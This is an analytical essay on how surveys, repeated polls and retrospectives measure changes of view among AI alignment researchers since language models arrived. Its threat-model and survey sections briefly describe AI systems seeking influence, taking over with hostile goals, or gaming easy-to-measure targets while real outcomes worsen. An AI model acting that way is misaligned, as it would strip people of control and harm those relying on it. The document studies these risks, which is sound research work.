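# Measuring changes of view among alignment researchers: surveys, repeated polls and public retrospectives

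## Alignment research, its surveys and its published changes of mind

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, especially systems more capable than people. The researcher Sam Bowman describes the problem informally, in wording that a 2022 Princeton University lecture borrows, as how to get AI systems with useful skills to "reliably use those skills to do things we want". Until about 2020, only a few small groups worked on this problem, and they mostly had to reason about machines that did not exist yet. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from huge quantities of human writing, then arrived. Many people inside and outside the field say these models changed what alignment researchers believe.

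The evidence on how alignment researchers' views have changed consists of a few surveys of people who work on the problem, some repeated polls of AI experts more widely, and a growing number of essays in which researchers describe how their own views changed.

Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that for most of the 2010s, many people working with AI thought humanity might have to solve alignment on the first try or go extinct, and that some researchers now think most of the work is done. One of them had quit a safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. But the article also quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. The researchers whose views changed a lot may be typical of their colleagues, or the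 journalist may have contacted them because their views had changed. The average opinion in a field can also shift without anyone changing their mind, if enough new people arrive with different views, so it matters who was in this field before language models and who is in it now.

### The early groups and the present size of the field

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the early groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and its researchers worked mainly on the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. Its staff studied many long-run risks, including those from AI. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI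 (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies that set out to build general AI, also had safety teams.

These groups disagreed about method. *What just happened?*, a 2026 history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 and is now openly critical of the AI companies, traces the split. MIRI researchers looked for problems that nobody could solve even in a much simplified setting, and they warned against drawing direct links from their work to applications. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, argued for what he called prosaic alignment, or preparing for powerful AI built with familiar machine learning methods and no new insight into the nature of intelligence. By around 2018, researchers had proposed three forms of "scalable oversight", meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them: Christiano's iterated amplification,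 Geoffrey Irving's debate and Leike's recursive reward modelling. Alignment researchers therefore never shared a single view that language models could overturn. A MIRI theorist and a member of OpenAI's safety team started from different assumptions, so the same news about GPT-3 could have surprised one of them and confirmed what the other expected.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the latest itemised count, puts the field at about 50 full-time equivalents in 2015. A reader who had been around at the time replied that 30 at most would be more accurate, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The error arose because the model makes the simplifying assumption that each organisation has had its present number of staff every year since its founding. DeepMind, founded in 2010 and credited with 30 safety researchers in 2025, is therefore counted as having 30 in 2010 as well.

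The 2025 count is roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and about 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. The author had estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, and *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) also gave a total of 400. For the new figures, the author listed 70 technical organisations, looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each one. The count includes full-time safety teams at the large AI companies but misses staff there who work on safety part of the time. Another reader noticed that the figures for past years rise in successive versions of the count, and suggested that the current one may be too low by 50 to 100%.

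80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, a February 2026 article from a nonprofit that gives career advice, gives a higher estimate of "a few thousand people", arguing that the 1,100 covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gave a lower figure in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". The estimates differ mostly because they count different groups of people.

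The number of conference papers on AI safety has also grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at AI conferences, counts 34 on AI safety in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Growth accelerated between 2023 and 2024, when the count more than tripled from 160 to 580. The 2025 total is more than two papers for each of the 600 technical researchers in the headcount, so many of the papers presumably came from people the headcount leaves out.

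If the two headcounts are accurate, the field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, and nearly two thirds of the later group arrived in between even if nobody left. The true share is probably lower, since the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. Still, anyone who compares the field before ChatGPT with the field today is comparing two largely different sets of people.

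The field's boundaries are also unclear. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses a list of 35 AI safety labs that includes MIRI and CHAI as well as Anthropic, Meta, Google Research and a British government institute. A separate community of AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as social bias, also uses the word "alignment" but disagrees with safety researchers about what it should mean. In the co-authorship data of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), over 80% of collaborations are within one of these two communities. When people say that alignment researchers changed their minds, they nearly always mean safety researchers, and the surveys of "alignment researchers" draw on the same group.

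### What language models changed about the systems under study

In the 2010s many researchers expected powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nothing in that process involved what people care about. Transformer notes that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could ever get an AI to understand human values. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned instead to continue text written by people, which is full of their opinions, manners and morals. It could discuss almost anything, but it did not reliably tell the truth or do as its user asked. The Princeton University lecture illustrates the problem with a request to GPT-3 for great investments that carry no risk. To make ChatGPT,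 which appeared in November 2022, OpenAI trained its models further on human judgements of their answers. Later coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and run software for long stretches with little human involvement, so researchers can watch what a system does as well as what it writes. New models arrive every few months, so researchers can repair a safety method that fails on one and try it on the next.

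The training method behind ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, owed a lot to alignment researchers. According to *What just happened?*, Christiano, Irving, Leike and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, first used it to teach programs simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models. It worked very well as engineering. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Alignment had become useful to people who wanted a better product. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, that usefulness, much more than curiosity or fear of catastrophe, is why the wider AI field finally took an interest. If so, many of the newcomers had not changed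 their minds, because they had never held the older views.

### The beliefs in question

Surveys and essays in this area repeatedly discuss the same few quantities, and arguments about who changed their mind often go wrong because people confuse one with another.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Surveys word it differently. One of the largest polls of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the same wording to question 241 language models. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, but that humans will probably lose control of their future, would give a high probability in answer to that question and a low one if asked about extinction alone.

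P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as a half-joke. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people who quote such figures do not all mean the same thing by "doom", and that the figures depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond. A P(doom) can therefore fall because alignment looks easier or because governments look more alert, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

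A threat model, which some surveys call a risk scenario, is an account of the steps by which AI would lead to catastrophe. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes several. In the classic one, AI goes very quickly from human level to far above it, and one or a few superintelligent systems act on goals that nobody has tested. In another, which comes from Christiano, people train AI systems to improve whatever is easy to measure, such as the number of crimes reported to the police. The systems improve the number (by making crimes harder to report) while what people actually wanted gets worse, and this happens without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In other threat models, countries go to war because of AI, or people deliberately use it to do terrible things. A researcher could switch from the first threat model to the second without changing their P(doom).

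Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to align highly capable AI, as distinct from how likely catastrophe is overall. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell told an audience in December 2025 that safe and aligned AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit lab Redwood Research, similarly describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". Someone with this view could decide that the technical problem is easier than they had feared and still expect things to go badly.

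A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The usual level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 80,000 Hours takes to mean systems that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. Definitions vary, and a stricter one gives a later date. *What just happened?* recalls a 2019 talk at DeepMind in which Leike argued for a timeline of about six years and found almost no support among his colleagues.

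All of these can change separately, even in one person. In the forum thread *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, one contributor's P(doom) had fallen from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had made governments take AI seriously. Their timeline had not changed, but their worry about the next five years had shifted from misaligned AI to people misusing AI. This person could fairly have answered either yes or no if asked whether language models had changed their mind.

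### Four kinds of source

A one-off survey records what a chosen group of people thought at one date. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran one on threat models, surveying people who work in AI safety and governance, whereas earlier polls had surveyed AI experts in general. This group includes people who know the arguments well, but also people who had already decided that the problem deserved their careers. Each person answered only once, so there are no earlier answers to compare with.

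In a repeated cross-section, a new sample of people answers the same questions at each date. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and colleagues have run several times since 2016. Comparing the samples can show that opinion among AI researchers has shifted, but not whether any particular researcher changed their mind, because each sample is made up of mostly different people.

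A panel asks the same people the same questions more than once and links their answers, so it records how each person's views changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes close to a small panel. Members of an audience at Harvard University answered four questions before a conversation about AI risk and the same four afterwards, a design that becomes a panel once each person's two answers are matched. The second questionnaire also asked how much people had heard or read about the subject before that day. That question relied on memory over only a few hours, whereas alignment researchers who describe their 2019 beliefs have to remember much further back.

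Their accounts are the fourth kind of source, the retrospective, in which people say now what they used to think and why they changed their minds. Retrospectives range from long essays to single paragraphs in forum threads. Journalists collect them too. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the neighbouring field that language models affected first, about the experience. Of the four kinds of source, only retrospectives explain at length why people changed their views, but they depend on the writer remembering correctly. *What just happened?* contains a small example of the difficulty. Its author complains that alignment researchers were for years unwilling to criticise the AI companies, but went back to an old post on the subject and found that they had strongly downvoted it themselves. The website had no record of the reason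 for the vote, and the author can only guess that they were afraid of alienating OpenAI at the time.

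## What counts as a changed view

Someone who says they changed their mind about alignment may have a new P(doom), a new threat model or a new judgement of how hard alignment is. They may have taken up a new research programme, with different questions and methods. Or they may only have a new employer, or a new vocabulary for what they were already doing. Probabilities, threat models and judgements of difficulty are beliefs, which outsiders can learn about only by asking. Research programmes, jobs and vocabulary leave public traces, so people often cite them as evidence that the field has changed its mind.

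### Changing one thing at a time

P(doom), threat models and judgements of difficulty can each change without the others, and what outsiders see can change without any of them. A researcher who works on the mathematics of idealised agents at a small nonprofit could switch to experiments on language models because her funder prefers them, without changing any of her beliefs. Or she could take her old project to an AI company that has more computers and start describing it in her new colleagues' terms.

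For claims about the field, conversion means a large change in one person's main beliefs about the problem. A new research programme or job is at most a weak sign of it. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over 20 years to see who moved towards deep learning after the neural network AlexNet did strikingly well at recognising images in 2012. They measured how much each person's new work overlapped with their earlier work. Most people moved a moderate distance, and those who were already successful or belonged to established teams moved more slowly. Researchers who stayed close to their old topics tended to publish more, but after 2012 their work tended to have less impact. So researchers had career reasons both to move and to stay, whatever they thought of neural networks. A publication list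 can date a change of programme to within a year or so, but it can't show whether the researcher's beliefs changed before the move, after it or not at all.

It is also hard to say how large a change has to be to count. Few people would say that the forum contributor whose P(doom) went from around 30% to around 25% in 2023 had undergone a conversion. Percentage points are a poor guide near the ends of the scale. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds of catastrophe by eleven, while going from 50% to 59%, also nine points, raises them by less than half. People also round their answers, and someone who gives 10% one week and 15% the next may have learned nothing in between. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but researchers can at least fix one before they look at the answers, and set it well above this kind of variation.

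### Four hard cases

One researcher has put P(doom) at 30% since 2016, but for different reasons over time. At first, 25 of the 30 points came from a sudden jump to superintelligence and 5 from everything else. Now 5 come from the jump and 25 from companies racing each other and people misusing AI. A survey that measured only P(doom) would record no change, even though the researcher has a new threat model and probably wants different things done about the risk. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for one set of reasons to shrink by exactly as much as another grew. Perhaps the 30% expresses a general level of worry, and the reasons came afterwards.

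Another researcher moves to language-model work because that is where the jobs and the evidence are. She still thinks her old theoretical questions matter, and she considers current models only weak evidence about superhuman ones, though better than none. Her views have not changed, even though her publication list looks just like that of someone whose views have. A few years of experiments may well change what she believes, but that change would date from those years rather than from the move.

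A third person's risk estimate rises only because their timeline shortened. Say they think the chance of catastrophe is 40% if AGI arrives before 2035 and 15% if it arrives later, since a later date leaves more time to prepare. When they gave an early arrival a 20% chance, their overall P(doom) was

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%.

After a run of impressive models they give an early arrival an 80% chance, and P(doom) becomes

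0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

A researcher can greatly change their forecast of when AGI will arrive while still believing what they did about how dangerous it would be at either the old date or the new one. A survey can distinguish this from a changed view of alignment only if it asks for the chance of catastrophe given a particular arrival date, or at least asks for the timeline separately.

The last case is a researcher whose P(doom) drifted down by about three points a year, from 60% in 2016 to 30% in 2026. They would not have said in any year that they had changed their mind, and two surveys a year apart would have shown no notable change. Over the decade, though, they went from thinking catastrophe more likely than not to thinking it fairly unlikely. It seems right to count this as a conversion if the question is whether they now hold a very different view. It doesn't support the stronger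 claim that language models converted them, because their estimate was falling just as fast before GPT-3 as after it. Supporting that claim would require dated answers from before and after GPT-3.

### Kuhn on conversion

The best-known account of scientists converting, much as religious believers do, is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that adherence to a "paradigm" drives a science in normal periods, partly by supplying puzzles for scientists to solve. He argued that supporters of rival paradigms partly talk past each other because they use the same words differently. For example, the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved understood "earth" to mean, in part, something that doesn't move. Kuhn concluded that logic and neutral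 observation can't move a person from one paradigm to another step by step. The change is "a conversion experience that cannot be forced", and it happens all at once or not at all, though not necessarily in an instant.

In a postscript, Kuhn distinguished persuasion from conversion. To persuade someone is to convince them that your view is better than theirs. A person has converted when they find themselves thinking and working inside the new view, often without having decided to. Some physicists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age were fully persuaded but never felt at home, and Kuhn compares them to foreigners who depend on the natives. Similarly, an alignment researcher might agree that language models are now the right thing to study but still think in terms of idealised agents when working through a problem. Their answers to an opinion survey would make them look converted.

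Kuhn's account of paradigm change fits alignment only loosely. The early alignment groups disagreed about method from the start, so they had no single paradigm to give up. Kuhn also treated conversion as all or nothing, so a researcher whose probability estimates drifted gradually would never count as having converted. His point that words change meaning between paradigms applies much better. In 2016, a researcher asked how hard "alignment" is might have pictured giving a superintelligence goals that nobody could ever correct. In 2026, the same researcher might picture getting a coding agent to follow instructions. If they answered "extremely hard" the first time and "manageable" the second, they may have been answering different questions.

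Kuhn cared less about individuals than people who borrow his terms usually do. He wrote that scientists take up a new paradigm for all sorts of reasons, including, in Kepler's case, sun worship. He wanted to explain how a whole community comes to agree again, and he described the process as "an increasing shift in the distribution of professional allegiances". That distribution can shift because people switch sides or because new people replace them.

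### Planck's remark and its tests

The physicist Max Planck thought that a scientific field's views change mostly because new people join it. He wrote in his autobiography that a new truth wins less because it convinces its opponents than because they die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". Thomas Kuhn quotes this alongside a passage in which Darwin says he does not expect to convince experienced naturalists and is counting on the young ones. But Kuhn believed that most scientists can eventually be persuaded, and that only some of the older ones hold out for life.

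Planck's remark contains two easily confused claims, that established scientists are slow to accept new ideas and that fields change mainly as new scientists replace older ones. Most tests address the first claim by checking whether older scientists accepted new ideas more slowly.

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested Planck's principle on British scientists after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among those who had accepted it by then, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. In *Max Planck on innovation and age*, Fischer cites a study of the written opinions of 78 scientists over the same decade, which also found that age had no influence on accepting evolution. He also quotes the philosopher Brad Wray, who calls Planck's principle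 "a myth".

Plate tectonics is an even worse case for Planck. Peter Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year in which each began to work on the assumption that the continents move. Those who had done so by 1963, when most geologists still thought the idea absurd, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap closed and then reversed only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Discussing these results in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) suggest that senior scientists had safer jobs and so could risk holding an unpopular view. By the early 1970s the great majority of earth scientists had accepted the idea, far too quickly for deaths and retirements to explain the change. Strictly speaking, Messeri dated changes in research rather than in belief, but here the two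 probably went together, since it would be odd to base one's work on moving continents while believing that they stood still. The same inference is weaker for safety researchers, who can study language models without holding any particular view about superintelligence.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how research subfields changed after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used the similarity of articles to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them over the same years with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The extra papers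 came mostly from people who worked in other fields. These papers built on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues claim less for this result than many people who cite it as proof that Planck was right. They studied ordinary biomedical research, not scientific revolutions, and they write that tests of the claim that established scientists resist revolutionary ideas have found little support for it. They counted papers and grants, which can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the newcomers may have disagreed with the star for years. They found little sign that stars used their power over money or journals to keep outsiders away, and think that the prospect of challenging someone so eminent deterred them. Alignment research also has famous founders, so a wider range of published opinion could come partly from people who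 always disagreed with them and had previously stayed out.

Some evidence does favour Planck. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports that Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that scientists early in their careers were more likely to try out newer ideas. Sobchuk and Beheim call the overall evidence mixed, and attribute this partly to some researchers looking only at people entering a field and others only at people leaving it. They measured both, along with changes within careers, for the topics of 23,162 works of English-language fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover explained more of the change than authors switching topics did, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Novelists don't have to give up a topic because the evidence went against it, so this result is of little use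 for judging how stubborn scientists are. But the importance of arrivals is relevant to alignment research, because its researchers are mostly too young for deaths to matter, and the field has grown so fast that newcomers could have changed its average opinion even if every earlier member stayed and none changed their views.

### Two fields with the same averages

Two imaginary fields have 100 researchers each. Everyone in both fields puts P(doom) at 50% in 2016, and everyone in both puts it at 20% in 2026. In one field, the same 100 people stay throughout and all change their minds. In the other, all 100 leave, still believing 50%, and 100 people who have always believed 20% replace them. Polls of the two fields would give identical results in both years, even if every researcher answered, unless the polls recorded who gave each answer.

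Sobchuk and Beheim simulated a less extreme version with 10,000 writers. In one simulation, writers who started out around a certain year wrote about a topic for the rest of their careers. In another, an event such as a war led writers of all ages to take up the topic. The topic became popular and then faded in both simulations, but the researchers could tell them apart because they knew who had written each book.

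What we can learn from a field's change of opinion depends on whether its researchers changed their minds or were replaced. If 100 well-informed people who expected catastrophe looked at language models and became less worried, that is some evidence that the models are reassuring, and their reasons would be worth reading. If 100 less worried people replaced them instead, the field would become less worried without anyone having been reassured. The newcomers may be right, but they may also have joined because they were never very worried, or because employers preferred people who weren't. Someone could still ask the 100 who left what they think now. Real fields fall between these extremes, and how much of a shift turnover could explain depends on how many people joined and left and what they believed.

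### What evidence of conversion has to contain

To show that a researcher converted, a source or a combination of sources needs five things.

1. The same person at both dates. Otherwise replacement could produce the whole change, as in the second imaginary field.
2. The same question, in the same words and about the same thing. A question about extinction and a question about losing control of the future are different questions, and "alignment" itself may mean something new to the person who answers.
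3. Two dates, with an answer from each. The earlier answer should come from a dated record, which is a forecast, post or survey response that the person put in writing when they held the view, because people may misremember what they used to think. To link the change to language models, the dates also have to fall on either side of the models' arrival, and a third, earlier answer would help to rule out a drift that was already under way.
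4. A large change in a main belief, by a standard that someone set before seeing the answers. A new job or research topic doesn't count by itself.
5. A reason. The person has to explain what moved them, in enough detail for a reader to tell whether they now see alignment differently or have only shortened their timeline or become more hopeful about governments.

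## Surveys of existential-risk researchers on risk, threat models and difficulty

Surveys of people who work on alignment are rare. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a catalogue from the group behind the largest polls of AI researchers, lists six surveys of AI experts on the risks of advanced AI and only two of experts on AI safety or governance. Those two date from August 2020 and May 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Several people have surveyed or interviewed the same community since, but each wrote new questions, so the results are good evidence of how much researchers disagreed at each date but much weaker evidence of whether anyone changed their mind in between.

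### Threat models in August 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent an online survey to 135 researchers to find out which threat models they thought most likely. Critics had attacked the original threat models, and most of the newer ones existed only as blog posts. The researchers worked independently or at organisations that included MIRI, FHI, CHAI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) responded.

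Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then give the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

1. Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. Clarke and colleagues named this scenario after Bostrom's 2014 book, which they later thought was a mistake, because the book describes many others.
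2. Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
3. Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. This scenario and the influence-seeking one both come from a 2019 essay by Christiano.
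4. War: humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.
5. Misuse: one or more people or groups deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

There was also an option for "other scenarios". Respondents answered on the assumption that the catastrophe occurs, so each answer was a share of their total risk. An answer of 20% for the superintelligence scenario meant a 2% chance of it happening for someone with a P(doom) of 10%, but a 16% chance for someone with a P(doom) of 80%. The design is good for comparing threat models, since people who disagree about the level of risk can still agree about its sources.

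None of the five scenarios stood out, with medians between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios", because most respondents gave any one scenario a low probability and a few gave it a very high one. Each scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. Most respondents (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, but not all to the same ones.

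For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more. Individual answers were on average 13 percentage points from the mean. Clarke and colleagues calculated that this distance would have been about 28 points under complete polarisation, with respondents split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The actual distance was nearly half that. The median respondent also rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair dice).

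Clarke and colleagues found only weak correlations between some of the scenarios, which is little evidence that respondents fall into a few schools, such as one that worries about both war and misuse. The true correlations may be stronger, since they had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical work gave somewhat more to AI systems with the wrong goals, but the gaps were small, on the order of 10% versus 15%.

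The high figure for "other scenarios" makes it hard to describe the field by its published threat models. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which nobody had written up publicly. Several also pointed out that the five listed scenarios overlapped. For example, if a war broke out because AI systems were pursuing the wrong goals, different people would have put it under different scenarios.

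In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, the median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined 50%, as much as everything else. Three quarters of respondents gave the classic superintelligence scenario no more than 20%. Many had apparently moved away from it, since 69% said they had lowered their estimate for it since joining the field, though that figure depends on their memories. Any claim that alignment researchers abandoned the classic scenario because of language models has to account for how few of them put most of their weight on it in 2020.

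### Two questions about the level of risk in 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked about the amount of risk instead. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He directly contacted MIRI's researchers and people who had recently left OpenAI. The number of recipients is approximate because representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy passed the questions on to their colleagues.

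Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. In a note, Bensinger explained that the first question compared our future with that of a world that put a huge effort into the problem. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working on technical safety for 200 years before anyone builds AGI.

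The median answer was 20% for too little research (mean about 30%) and 30% for AI systems not doing what people intended (mean about 40%). Even among those who left comments, answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

The comments show that respondents with similar numbers often interpreted the questions differently. One respondent gave 20% to both questions but could not tell whether "drastically less" included a wonderful future that could have been even better, or only a terrible one, and tried to choose a number between the two readings. Another gave 10% and 50%, and had counted futures that go badly because nobody ever develops advanced AI. They wrote that the 50% would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. A third, who gave 15% and 30%, took the research question to mean that the ten thousand researchers hand over a blueprint, which the people who build AGI might then ignore. This respondent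 would have doubled the 15% if the researchers built the system themselves.

Pessimistic respondents had the same trouble. The one who gave 98% and 96% expected some developers not to care what their systems did, and had to decide whether the resulting deaths counted as unintended. If they didn't, the 96% became about 85%. Bensinger published these comments with the numbers, so readers can tell disagreements about AI from disagreements about wording, which most surveys don't allow.

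### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

Clarke and colleagues had also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The question was not the main purpose of their survey, and they left it out of their published summary. The median answer was about 10% and the mean 23%, and *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the range as 0.1% to 100%.

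Clarke and colleagues' median of 10% in August 2020 looks inconsistent with Bensinger's median of 30% in May 2021, because Clarke and colleagues asked the broader question. Their question covered every kind of catastrophe in which AI plays an essential part, including war, misuse, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI badly. Bensinger's question, about unintended behaviour, left most of that out. Someone who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what people want should see at least a 30% chance of catastrophe from AI in general.

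Wording probably explains some of this. "Existential catastrophe" sounds like a disaster, and some people may have read it as extinction even though the definition included much more. A fairly pleasant future, on the other hand, might seem to fit the description "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. Definitions also differ on how much has to be lost. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could reach, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, counts only the loss of most of humanity's potential. A respondent who shared Bensinger's predictions but used Ord's definition would have given a lower number than Bensinger did.

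The two surveys also collected answers differently. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 probabilities, starting at 0.0001%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger let respondents type any number, and thinks such a list makes low answers look normal. Most respondents seem to have had no firm number in mind, and those respondents might well have picked something from the middle of the list.

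Differences in who answered may explain part of the gap between the surveys, but not all of it. MIRI was the most pessimistic of the organisations, and its staff gave a median of 70% to Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour. They made up five of the 27 people who told him where they worked, but only one of the 43 who told Clarke and colleagues. Removing those five would lower Bensinger's mean only from 40% to about 35%. The other 22 people who named an employer had a mean of 28%, close to the 2020 mean of 23%, but their median of 26% was still far above the 2020 median of 10%. Reaching these figures also means dropping 17 people who gave no affiliation, some of whom may have had nothing to do with MIRI.

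Respondents also knew that the survey came from Bensinger, who had argued publicly that the risk was high. He decided to run it after a forum discussion in which he had criticised someone else's low estimate. He warned that people who had followed the discussion might have adjusted their answers towards his, or given higher ones out of politeness. People who thought the subject overblown may also have been less inclined to answer a colleague known to disagree with them. Nobody can work out the size of these effects from the answers.

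Chance is a weaker explanation. If the answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of 24 points, as in a 2026 survey of similar people, the means of two random samples of 75 and 44 people from the same population would typically differ by about 5 points. The actual means differ by 17. But neither group was a random sample, so this calculation suggests only that luck alone is unlikely to have produced the gap, and it can't show that opinion had changed.

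Some researchers may have become more worried in those nine months, but inferring this from the two medians requires assuming that the wording, the list of options, the mix of employers and Bensinger's reputation made no difference, or that their effects cancelled out. The respondent who would have gone from 50% to 15% on a different reading of the same sentence would have changed their answer by 35 points without changing their beliefs. Answers also differed when Clarke and colleagues deliberately varied the question. Their respondents' median was 10% for a catastrophe at any time, 5% for one within 50 years, and 25% for a world in which the movements that had founded much of the field did no further work on AI safety. Someone who took the 5% and the 25% from different years, and ignored the conditions, could wrongly conclude that researchers had become much more worried.

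The best way to settle the matter would have been to ask the same people both questions, or to ask each question of a random half of them. Neither was done, but the 2020 and 2021 surveys both found, regardless of the exact wording, that people who had thought hard about AI risk and often worked in the same buildings gave answers ranging from almost zero to near certainty.

### High risk and lower priority in 2026

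The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for prominent people working on AI safety and other existential risks. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who consented. Critics have disputed how well the invitees represent the field.

The attendees gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question set a deadline, unlike the main risk questions in the surveys by Bensinger and by Clarke and colleagues. It also didn't mention AI, so it wasn't strictly a question about P(doom), although most respondents evidently had AI in mind.

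Attendees disagreed about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. The median of 25% therefore includes some futures that attendees would be content with, so comparing it with the 10% from 2020 does not show that worry more than doubled.

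The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The mean was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, the threat that made many people join the field, and +0.78 for takeover by a group of humans with AI's help, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state.

The attendees could have been very worried about misaligned AI and still answered that less should be done about it, because the question was about changes "on the current margin", that is, about where the next person or dollar should go. Suppose someone puts the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 20% and by humans at 5%. If a hundred groups already work on misaligned AI and three on human takeover, this person could sensibly want the next group to work on human takeover. Some respondents may also have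 imagined a fixed budget, where giving more to one problem means giving less to another. And a person who thinks misalignment very dangerous but doubts more research would help could answer "less" out of pessimism.

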